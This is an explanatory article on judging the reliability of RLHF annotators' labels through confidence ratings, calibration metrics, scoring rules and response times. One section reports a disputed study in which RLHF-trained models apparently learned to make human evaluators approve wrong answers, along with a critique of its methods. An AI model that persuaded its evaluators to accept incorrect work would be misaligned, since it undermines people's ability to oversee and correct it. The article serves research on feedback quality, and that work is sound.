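# Measuring the Reliability of Human Feedback from Confidence Ratings, Response Times and Other Interface Signals

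## What a feedback interface records and what makes a label trustworthy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers pay people, known as annotators, to make these judgments, and each recorded judgment is a label. Developers use labels both to train models and to evaluate finished ones, so a careless or confused label harms both training and evaluation. The label "A is better" looks the same whether it came from a careful expert or someone who was distracted. A feedback interface can record more than the label, such as how sure the annotator was and how long they took. A reliability signal is anything in the record besides the label that bears on whether to trust it.

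### From one comparison to a reward model

In one item from HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, a user who has been asking a chatbot for date ideas writes that board games are a great idea and asks whether there are any others it would recommend. In answer A, the chatbot claims to be an expert on board games and offers to help design a custom one. In answer B, it suggests dancing, a hike, cooking together or taking a class. The original annotator chose A. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed part of the dataset in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* and count that label as a plain mistake.

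This format, in which the annotator chooses between two outputs, is called a pairwise comparison. According to *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the annotator has to read the conversation and both answers, find the passages that correspond, go back and forth between them, weigh each difference and then express the overall judgment in one click. Interfaces vary in what they let the annotator express. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) lists six, including an early one for simulated agents that had keys for a tie and for "can't tell", HH-RLHF, which reduces the judgment to a binary choice, and the one for OpenAI's InstructGPT, where annotators ranked four to nine answers at once and the developers then split each ranking into pairs. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can introduce many wrong labels.

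Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the rest of the path. If several annotators judged the same item, the developer merges their labels, often by majority vote. The merged labels then train a reward model, which learns to give any answer a score. Finally the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. (Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the labels directly.)

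The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the conversation and r is the reward model's score. When the two responses score equally, an annotator has a 50% chance of picking A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 95% if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels.

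The formula also shows that a wrong label has the most effect when the reward model already strongly favors the right answer. The pull of one label on the score difference is 1 − σ(lead of the chosen answer). If the model already scores B two points above A on the board-game item, a correct label for B has a pull of 0.12, while a mistaken label for A has a pull of 0.88.

The formula has no term for the annotator. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states the underlying assumptions that all annotators are identical, with the same amount of noise, and that every comparison is an independent draw. The model also cannot represent ties, and it handles differences in taste poorly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences among annotators who differ; identifying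 that mix requires rankings of three or more answers.

Two common repairs describe different kinds of bad annotator. The first multiplies the score difference by a personal factor γ, giving σ(γ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))). An annotator with a small positive γ errs mostly on close pairs and still gets obvious ones right. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) calls the second a correctness channel. Each annotator has a fixed probability q of reporting the choice the model would have produced, and otherwise reports the opposite. This annotator also errs on obvious pairs, like someone who sometimes clicks without looking.

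### Why a label can be wrong

Suppose the label for A really is wrong. Several quite different things could have happened.

An annotator who isn't paying attention may choose answer A just because it repeats the words "board games" from the question. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reports interviews with ten researchers who had experience of annotation projects. They mostly attributed such errors to fatigue and to shortcuts like keyword matching, and seldom regarded them as cheating. A lack of competence is more persistent than inattention. Judging dating advice takes little expertise, but *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, which an annotator without the medical knowledge marks false both times it is shown.

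An annotator may also have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, build on sixty years of research showing that people readily answer survey questions they have no opinion on. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, they found one person who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. In 25 they concluded that no real preference existed, and in 14 that the annotator had formed one on the spot. They had to judge this from the content, since a gap between two ratings doesn't show its cause, but the greeting ratings are hard to explain unless the person had no real preference. An interface can also force arbitrary choices, as when Yeh and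 colleagues describe annotators who had to choose between two harmful or two false answers because there was no "both are bad" button.

Misreading the criterion is harder to spot. The instructions ask which answer is more helpful, and the annotator takes "helpful" to mean warm and encouraging, which answer A arguably is. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. This annotator may be attentive, able and consistent but still answer a different question from the one the developer meant.

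Finally, the annotator may have pasted the item into another chatbot and copied its verdict. Harvey and colleagues treat this as a separate category, "identity". Even if the copied verdict is sensible, it doesn't measure what a person prefers.

### Disagreement that is nobody's mistake

None of this covers the annotator who read both answers closely, understood the instructions and still prefers A. The board-game item leaves some room for that preference, because "any others" could mean other board games. Yeh and colleagues concede this but add that answer A does not recommend any other board games either.

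Disagreement of this kind seems to be common. When Yeh and colleagues sorted the items on which annotators agreed least, they attributed 37% to different thresholds (such as how bad an answer must be to count as unhelpful), 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions and 2% to mislabelling. The 2% probably understates error overall, because a mistake that every annotator makes produces no disagreement and never enters the sample. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples and pure error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases, so a developer who deletes contested labels as noise is mostly removing differences of opinion.

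It is hard to separate a misread criterion from a legitimate difference, and where the line falls depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case anyone who weighs warmth above information when the designers would not has made an error. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public whose verdict settles the matter, in which case their way of weighing things is what the developer wants to collect. Developers seldom state which role they have in mind. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) did, telling 3,603 annotators in five countries to follow their own opinion instead of an external rubric. Without a rubric to misread, it is difficult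 to say what would make a label wrong.

### Item, annotator and label

People use "reliability" loosely for three quantities: how difficult the item is, how reliable the annotator is in general, and how likely this one label is to be right.

Chew and colleagues use a statistical model to separate the effects of an item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and the annotator's state at the moment. Each adds to or subtracts from a hidden score, which a curve like the one in the Bradley-Terry formula converts into the probability of a correct label. They fitted the model to labels that four annotators gave to 500 items in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Ambiguity had by far the largest effect, raising the odds of departing from the consensus about ninefold. By the model's coefficients, that raises a typical annotator's chance of error from roughly 6% to 35%.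 The comparison is partly circular, since the researchers derived their marker of ambiguity from patterns in the annotations themselves, but it shows how an able annotator can look bad after getting many ambiguous items by chance.

An annotator's reliability can differ from the probability that a particular label is right. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and chooses A, while two others are each right 60% of the time and choose B, the odds on A are 9 × (2/3)², or 4 to 1. This assumes that A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand and that the three annotators err independently. The first annotator's label therefore has an 80% chance of being right, and the other two labels have a 20% chance, even though they are the majority.

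Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this kind of calculation to whole datasets, estimating the annotators' reliability and the probable answers together. They criticize standard training for treating a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time, the winning answer has a 70% chance of being the better one after a 3-to-2 vote and a nearly 99% chance after a 5-to-0 vote. All such calculations assume that each comparison has a correct answer, which the disputes over taste put in doubt.

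### A sample log record

The record below is invented, but researchers already collect most of its contents. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes an interface that records a preference, an "unsure" mark, a written reason and the time spent. The input format in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) has fields for the label, the response time (from the item's appearance to the submission), the annotator's identity and a session timestamp.

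| Field | Value | Possible cause of a bad label |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A better | Lack of competence or a misread criterion, if it clashes with a known answer or with other annotators |
| Confidence rating | 60% sure | Lack of competence, or no settled preference |
| Preference strength | A slightly better | No settled preference |
| Time shown | 14:02:10 | Needed to work out the response time |
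| Time submitted | 14:02:17 | Inattention, if the gap is too short for reading |
| Scroll depth | A 100%, B 50% | Inattention: half of B never appeared on screen |
| Revisions | 0 | No settled preference, if the annotator keeps switching |
| Position of each answer | A left, B right | Inattention, if the annotator picks the left answer whatever it contains |
| Session position | Item 148 of 160 | Inattention through fatigue |

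Confidence and preference strength are separate fields because an annotator can be certain that answer A is only slightly better, or suspect that it is far better but lack the knowledge to check. Response time may also indicate preference strength. In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until they have enough to decide, and close calls take longer. Recording each answer's position helps only if the interface shuffles the answers between left and right. Otherwise, a habit of clicking left can't be distinguished from a real preference for the answers on the left.

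This record looks bad. The two answers run to about eighty words together, and the annotator spent seven seconds on them, late in a long session, with half of B out of view. But most fields, taken singly, have an innocent explanation. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read while they compared answers, and note that skipping much of the text can mean carelessness or that one answer was clearly inferior from its first lines. Going back and forth can be indecision or caution. An annotator who misreads a criterion still reads everything, takes their time and reports high confidence, so the mistake barely shows up in the log of a single comparison. A long pause with no scrolling might mean that the annotator copied a verdict from another chatbot or that they took a phone call.

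### Testing a reliability signal

Each of these fields is useful only if it distinguishes right labels from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Measuring discrimination requires an independent check on the labels, which researchers can get in four ways. All four have problems when there is no correct answer.

The most direct way to test a signal is to mix in gold questions, which have a known answer, and check whether, say, fast labels are wrong more often than slow ones. This works for facts, but for preferences the "known" answer is somebody's earlier opinion. Shi and colleagues tested an interface that breaks chatbot answers into separate claims, and found that it raised the accuracy of 160 online participants by about 5%, measured against the labels in HH-RLHF. On an item like the board-game one, a participant who sensibly picked B would have been counted as wrong. Developers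 can avoid this by using only gold questions so easy that no attentive person could dispute them, but then they learn little about how the signal behaves on close ones.

Another option is to show the same item again later and check whether the signal predicted which answers would change. This needs no correct answer, because it compares people with themselves. It can be a harsh standard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants who repeated their comparisons after three days favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. Some of those reversals must come from carelessness and some from people being torn between two good answers, and repeating the item is not enough to tell them apart. The method also misses errors when an annotator misreads the criterion the same way twice. The choice of standard can reverse a finding. When Chew and colleagues counted as errors the labels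 that annotators themselves rejected two months later, the odds of error for ambiguous items went from nine times those of other items to about a third lower.

The easiest test is to compare an annotator's labels with those of other annotators, since many projects already collect several labels per item. de Langis and colleagues had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs and found that agreement tended to be higher when annotators re-read an answer and lower when reading times were long. But annotators can agree because they all misunderstood the instructions in the same way. Coyne also argues that there is no reason to expect much agreement among annotators who are supposed to represent a varied public. A signal that predicts agreement may only identify the annotators who share the majority's taste.

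The last approach tests whether the signal helps to train a better model, rather than judging individual labels. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with response times as an extra input, then trained them again with the times shuffled at random among the comparisons. In their simulations, shuffling removed the improvement, which indicates that the times themselves carried information. The method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Testing is harder with real annotators because the model is usually scored against more labels from the same kind of people. If most of them prefer long answers because long answers look thorough, a model that learns the same habit scores well. A simulation avoids this problem because the true scores are known, but only because the researchers wrote the link between time and preference into the data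 themselves.

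## Confidence ratings: how to ask for them and test them

A confidence rating is an annotator's own estimate of how likely their label is to be right, and giving one can take as little as one extra click. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, quote Henmon, an early psychologist who studied such ratings. He found that confident judgments were more often right on the whole, but that confidence "is not a reliable index of accuracy". How much a developer can learn from the ratings depends a good deal on how the question is worded.

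### Confidence and preference strength

"How sure are you?" can mean several things. Suppose an annotator compares two lists of date ideas that are identical except that one ends with a picnic and the other with a walk. The annotator is certain that the lists are almost equally good. If the interface makes them choose, they click A, but they aren't at all sure that A is better. If then asked how sure they are, they could reasonably answer "very" or "not at all".

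We can picture the annotator's opinion as a bell curve over the possible differences in quality between A and B. The centre of the curve is the preference strength, which is the annotator's best guess of how much better A is. The confidence that A is better is the share of the area under the curve that lies above zero. The table shows this confidence for four invented opinions, with quality measured in Bradley-Terry reward points.

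| Opinion | Best guess of A's lead | Standard deviation | Confidence that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is definitely better, but only slightly | 0.1 | 0.05 | 98% |
| A is much better if its medical claim is true, which the annotator can't check | 2 | 4 | 69% |
| The answers are equally good | 0 | 0.05 | 50% |
| No idea | 0 | 4 | 50% |

An annotator who is certain of a tie and one who has no idea would both report 50%. To tell them apart, the developer needs a second question or separate buttons, like the "tie" and "can't tell" keys in the early interface for simulated agents.

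Later preference datasets have often blurred the distinction between confidence and strength of preference. When OpenAI collected comparisons of summaries in 2020, annotators marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. In 2023, Meta's annotators for Llama 2 instead rated how much better one response was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". That last option combines annotators who found the responses about equal with those who couldn't tell which was better. MultiPref's "slightly" and "clearly" better ratings, which researchers have also used in training, measure strength too.

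### Choosing a scale

Numerical ratings are the easiest to test, because a developer can check whether an annotator is right about 80% of the time when they report 80% confidence. But the bottom of the scale needs a clear label. With two possible answers, a pure guess is right half the time, so a literal probability should never go below 50%. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people two-choice questions with a slider from 0% to 100%. They treated 0% as a pure guess in their analysis, so 60% meant an 80% chance of being right, but a participant who took the percentages literally would have marked a guess as 50%. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also used a 0 to 100 scale when they asked people to judge claims true or false. Anyone who took that scale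 literally and rated their answer at 30% would have been saying that the opposite answer was more likely. A scale from "50%, pure guess" to "100%, certain" avoids this confusion.

Another option is to collect the label and the confidence rating with a single question. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked evaluators how likely a model's output was to be correct and offered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The researchers counted only ratings above 50% as approval, so an evaluator who was undecided and chose 50% counted as rejecting the output.

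Short verbal scales, such as "guessing", "fairly sure" and "certain", are quicker and require no arithmetic. People mean different things by the same words, but Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, point out that "50%" may not mean the same to two annotators either. The developer can use gold questions to find out what the words mean. If annotators get 75% of gold questions right when they say "fairly sure", then "fairly sure" means about 75%, at least on items like those. The main drawback of a three-word scale is that it can sort labels into only three groups.

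Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, did not ask annotators for numbers because psychologists have found that people are poor at giving them. This argument seems weaker for pairwise comparisons, since the research they cite finds pronounced overconfidence when people have to give a numerical range but generally little on two-choice questions. In their interface, annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each option in turn. They chose this over having annotators tick every option that applies, because people tend to tick the first plausible one and think less about the others.

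A developer could adapt this to comparisons by asking whether A is a good answer and then whether B is. Annotators could then reject both, which they can't do in an interface with no "both are bad" button. If they said yes to both, the developer still wouldn't know which answer is better.

### Soft labels from individual annotators

The most detailed tests of these formats come from image labelling, where researchers use the ratings to build soft labels, which give a probability to each possible answer instead of picking one. The older method is to count votes, so if 40 of 50 people call a picture a frog, "frog" gets 80%. Collins and colleagues point out that vote counts can miss annotators' uncertainty. If every annotator is 51% sure that a picture shows one thing and 49% sure that it shows another, they all vote for the first, and it gets 100%.

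The researchers recruited 248 people to label small, blurry pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard image set with ten categories. They mostly chose pictures that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Each person gave the most likely category with a probability, could add a second with its own probability, and ticked any categories the picture definitely didn't show. If someone answered "truck, 70%" and "automobile, 20%", the researchers spread the missing 10% over the categories the person had not ruled out.

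Labels from about six of these annotators per picture trained image classifiers roughly as well as votes from about 51 people. But each detailed response took a median of 32 seconds, against 1.8 seconds for a plain label, so six detailed responses took about 192 seconds and 51 votes about 92. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is unclear when total time is counted. The format makes more sense where annotators are hard to find, as in medicine, than where they are easy to find and paid by the hour.

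Pavlovic and colleagues recruited 480 people through Prolific. Each labelled about 70 images of digits, so each image received six responses on average. Some images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the rest were computer-generated shapes that lie between two digits. An annotator might answer "yes" to 4, "unsure" to 9 and "no" to everything else. The researchers turned such answers into soft labels in two ways. If "unsure" counts as much as "yes", 4 and 9 get 50% each. If it counts half as much, 4 gets 67% and 9 gets 33%.

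In earlier studies, models trained on new soft labels may have done better simply because collecting new responses also corrected wrong labels. In this study, the annotators' favourite answer differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the generated ones. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues also trained models on the new favourite answer alone, without probabilities. On images where annotators had not all agreed, soft labels still raised the accuracy of their most capable model from 73.7% to 76.6% on MNIST and from 60.7% to 65.1% on the generated digits. Soft labels also brought the model's probabilities much closer to the annotators' own. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two (zero means a perfect match) fell from 1.66 to 0.67 on MNIST and from 0.91 to 0.48 on the generated digits.

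Both studies suggest that the exact degree of doubt matters less than knowing what else the annotator considered. Pavlovic and colleagues got almost the same results whether they counted "unsure" fully or half. When Collins and colleagues discarded the probabilities and split the label evenly between an annotator's top two categories, the classifiers' average error (cross-entropy) rose only from 1.281 to 1.300, well within the margin of error. It is risky to apply these results to chatbot comparisons with only two options, because the alternative is always the other answer and only the degree of doubt is left to learn.

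A model that reproduces people's doubts has also not shown that the doubts were justified. Checking that takes gold questions.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose annotators A, B and C each answer the same 100 gold questions, and each gets 80 right. Only their confidence ratings differ.

| Annotator | Ratings | Calibration error | Brier score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
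| A | 90% on 50 items (45 right), 70% on 50 items (35 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| B | 80% on every item | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| C | 95% on every item | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.5 |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. To measure it, the developer groups the items by rating, takes the gap between the average rating and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

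$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\,p_k - a_k\,\big|$$

Here group k contains n_k of the N items, p_k is its average rating, and a_k is the share that the annotator got right. A is perfectly calibrated, because 45 of 50 is 90% and 35 of 50 is 70%, and so is B. C claims 95% confidence but gets 80% right, an error of 0.15.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A gave a 90% rating to 45 of their 80 right labels and 5 of their 20 wrong ones, and 70% to the rest. The chance that the right label has the higher rating is 45/80 × 15/20, or 0.42, and the chance of a tie is 0.47, so A's area is 0.42 + 0.47/2, or 0.66. B and C each gave all their labels the same rating, so every pair is a tie and they score 0.5,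 the same as random ratings.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between the rating and the outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. A's 90% ratings score 0.01 each when A is right and 0.81 when A is wrong, and they average 0.09. A's 70% ratings average 0.21, and the overall score is 0.15.

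A little algebra splits the score into three parts, with ā as the annotator's overall accuracy:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{accuracy}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{separation}}$$

All three annotators start with a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A's penalty falls by 0.01 for separating better labels from worse ones, and C's rises by 0.0225 for overconfidence. So C's harmless habit of saying 95% raises the penalty by more than twice as much as A's useful information lowers it.

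Suppose, as an extreme case, that annotator D gives a confidence of 60% on all 80 right labels and 50% on all 20 wrong ones. D's Brier score is 0.178, worse than B's, because D is far too underconfident. A developer who chose annotators by Brier score would therefore keep B and drop D, even though D gave lower ratings to every wrong label than to any right one, for an area under the curve of 1.

### Recalibrating the ratings

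C's overconfidence is easy to correct. Since C is right on 80% of gold questions, the developer replaces every 95% rating with 80%. C's calibration error falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.16, the same as B's.

The area under the curve remains 0.5 because C's hundred labels still all have the same confidence rating after the correction. If C labels another hundred items, the developer can expect about 20 mistakes but can't tell from the ratings which labels are wrong. With A, the developer can check just the labels rated 70%, which make up half of the total, and expect to find three quarters of the mistakes.

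If an annotator uses several ratings, the developer can replace each one with the accuracy it had on gold questions, or fit a smooth curve when there are too few gold questions for that. A common choice adjusts the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The constant a shifts all the ratings up or down, and a value of b below 1 pulls extreme ratings towards the middle. As long as b is positive, the labels stay in the same order, so the area doesn't change. Recalibration can fix D completely by turning 60% into 100% and 50% into 0%, but it can't create a difference between labels that the annotator rated the same.

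Correcting each annotator's ratings also takes many gold questions. If an annotator's true accuracy at some rating is 80%, an estimate from 20 questions has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and one from 100 questions still has a standard error of 4. Pooling annotators reduces this error, but it gives the same correction to underconfident and overconfident annotators. The correction also only fits items that resemble the gold questions. If the gold questions are easier than the ordinary items, the corrected ratings will still be too high.

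### Allowing for difficulty with meta-d'

A less obvious flaw of the area under the curve is that it depends on how hard the items are. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who is purely guessing. Such a person is right only by luck, so they can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, however self-aware they are. An annotator with a hard batch will therefore tend to get a lower area than an equally self-aware colleague with an easy one.

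Meta-d' ("meta-d-prime") is meant to correct for this, using signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each comparison gives the annotator a noisy impression, which can be represented as a point on a line. They choose A if the point falls on one side of a cut-off and B if it falls on the other, and they feel more certain the further it is from the cut-off. The annotator's skill, d', is the distance between the average impression when A is better and the average when B is better, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Someone who is right 80% of the time and doesn't lean towards either answer has a d' of 1.68.

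Once d' is known, the theory also predicts how well a person's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones if their ratings used all the evidence behind their choices. Meta-d' reverses this calculation. It is the d' that someone who rated themselves this way would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Annotator A's meta-d' is about 1.32, and B's and C's are zero. Dividing meta-d' by actual d' gives what Fleming and Lau call metacognitive efficiency, which is ideally 1. A's is 0.79, so roughly a fifth of the evidence behind A's choices is missing from the ratings.

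The measure was designed for laboratory tasks with items of about equal difficulty, which chatbot answers seldom have. It is also noisy. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures, including meta-d' and the area under the curve, on six large datasets. One test altered 2% of the ratings, lowering confidence where people had been right and raising it where they had been wrong. Scores fell on every measure, as they should. But with 50 items per person, the average drop was only about a third of the scores' ordinary random fluctuation, and matching that fluctuation took 400 items. Most of the measures also had poor test-retest reliability, meaning that a person's score on one occasion poorly predicted their score on another. When each annotator answers only a few dozen gold questions, these measures are probably safer for comparing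 rating formats across a whole workforce than for ranking individuals.

### Paying for honest ratings

Annotators have little reason to think hard about a confidence rating unless something depends on it. But if the developer pays more for confident right answers, annotators may have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a rating of r earns r dollars when the label is right and 1 − r dollars when it is wrong. An annotator who is 80% sure expects to earn 68 cents by reporting 80% and 80 cents by reporting 100%.

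A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which people maximize their expected pay by reporting what they really believe. Paying a dollar minus the Brier penalty is one example. If an annotator believes that a label is right with probability p and reports r, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

The annotator can't change p(1 − p). The other term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the annotator does best by reporting honestly. The developer can score only items with known answers (gold questions), but annotators who can't tell which items those are have a reason to be honest on every item.

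However, the incentive is weak. An annotator who is 80% sure but reports 90% loses one cent of the dollar on average, which few people would notice.

Risk aversion can also distort the ratings. Under this scheme a report of 50% pays 75 cents whether or not the label is right, while a report of 80% pays 96 cents if it's right and 36 cents if it's wrong. An annotator who dislikes gambling will therefore report a confidence closer to 50% than they really have. For instance, if the value they place on money grows with its square root and they are 80% sure, their best report is about 74%. Such ratings look underconfident even when the annotator knows exactly how reliable they are. The effect should be smaller when the developer adds up payments over hundreds of items, since good and bad luck then mostly cancel out. The developer can also let the score determine the annotator's chance of winning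 a fixed prize. With only two possible outcomes, annotators want the highest chance of winning however they feel about risk, and by the same algebra honest reports give them that chance.

Wen and colleagues' study used a payment scheme that was far from proper. For judging programs, they paid $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $4 for a correct one at 75%. An "unsure" earned $2, as did a wrong verdict at 75%, and a wrong verdict given with full confidence earned $1. Under these rules, even an evaluator who is guessing at random expects $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the ratings as true probabilities. On reading questions they paid only for correctness, so the confidence rating affected pay only through the verdict it implied.

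Scoring rules work poorly when there is no correct answer. If the developer pays for agreement with the majority, annotators earn the most by reporting the chance that other people agree with them. An annotator who is certain that they prefer A, but expects only 60% of others to prefer it, should then report 60%. Collins and colleagues deliberately asked for something like this, telling participants to consider how 100 other workers might respond. That can work for naming what is in a picture, but it is a bad way to find out what an individual likes.

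### Evaluators who are confident and wrong

Chatbots produce a lot of persuasive text, which can change how an annotator's confidence relates to their accuracy. In the examples so far, we assumed that this relationship was roughly the same from one item to the next.

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval (RLHF) makes people more likely to approve its wrong answers. People evaluated two models before and after RLHF, one that answers questions about long stories and one that writes programs. The 35 reading evaluators had three minutes per question, and the 10 programming students had ten minutes per program. After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved more of their wrong answers. On the reading task, the approval rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programming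 task, it rose from 30% to 48%.

The confidence ratings were little help in spotting the evaluators' mistakes. On the reading task, evaluators marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence after the model was trained with RLHF. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew that code often has hidden bugs. Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

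There are serious doubts about how the researchers trained the models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. They estimate that this made more than 85% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in one of the three set-ups.

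This undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it weakens the finding about people less. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and evaluators did approve the trained model's wrong answers with high confidence, however the model became so persuasive. The time limit is a better reason to doubt that finding, because three minutes is too short to read a story of that length, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument more than a careful annotator would.

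Other experiments avoid the dispute by telling the AI which side to argue. Rahman and colleagues had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions, two AI systems argued opposite sides. In others, a single AI adviser argued one side, which was wrong half the time. People were right 70% of the time after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231, and 60% of the time after hearing the single adviser, with a Brier score of 0.335. In both conditions, people were most overconfident when they gave ratings above 80%.

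Both scores are worse than people would have got by giving the same rating every time. Always saying 70% after a debate would have scored 0.21, and always saying 60% after the single adviser would have scored 0.24. The ratings after the single adviser were even worse than always saying 50%. The ambiguous 0 to 100 scale may explain some of this, but the single adviser also made people more confident in their mistakes. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, those who started wrong and stayed wrong became 20 points more confident after hearing the adviser, compared with 10 points after a debate.

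The size of the problem varies between people. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared 21 human judges selected partly for the quality of their explanations. Their accuracy and Brier scores varied widely when a lone AI argued for the wrong answer, and much less when it argued for the right one. An annotator who looks well calibrated on ordinary items may therefore do badly on misleading ones, and recalibrating on the ordinary items wouldn't correct for that.

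The largest gap between confidence and accuracy appears in Jones and colleagues' experiments from November 2026. In the first, 123 students answered 30 tricky questions about science and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI model. On the last of the five, the AI always argued against the student's answer, whether or not it was right. Average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. On this scale 0% meant a pure guess, so 76% corresponds to an 88% chance of being right, nearly double the actual 47%. Some of the increase may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers had picked questions on which each student was especially unsure, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. That would not explain why the students ended up so confident when they were right less than half the time.

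Initial confidence offers some protection against being persuaded of a wrong answer. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and had the AI argue for the wrong answer. Even so, 42% of the students gave up the right answer after a conversation with the AI, compared with 17% after a one-line message that stated the wrong answer without an argument.

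Much of this seems to come from how the text sounds. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews research on how AI assistance affects people's judgment of their own knowledge. In one experiment with 301 participants, longer explanations made people trust an AI's answers more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In another, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. If annotators react the same way, one very confident answer could inflate their confidence ratings on later items. Koch also cites a study in which explanations improved people's self-knowledge by making it easy to see where the AI's reasoning differed from their own.

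Prompt feedback also helps. When Jones and colleagues told students the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded only 21% of them to give up their confident, correct answer, compared with 67% for an AI that had been right each time. Without feedback, the unreliable AI persuaded 48% and the reliable one 38%, a difference that could easily be chance. Annotators seldom get such feedback, because a developer who already knew the answers would have little need for their labels. The exception is gold questions, whose answers are already known. A developer who includes some with a well-argued wrong answer can warn annotators that persuasive text may be wrong and measure how well their confidence predicts their accuracy on such text.

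## Response time as a check on attention

An annotator can report high confidence in a comparison they barely read. The simplest use of response time is to flag labels submitted too quickly for the annotator to have read the material.

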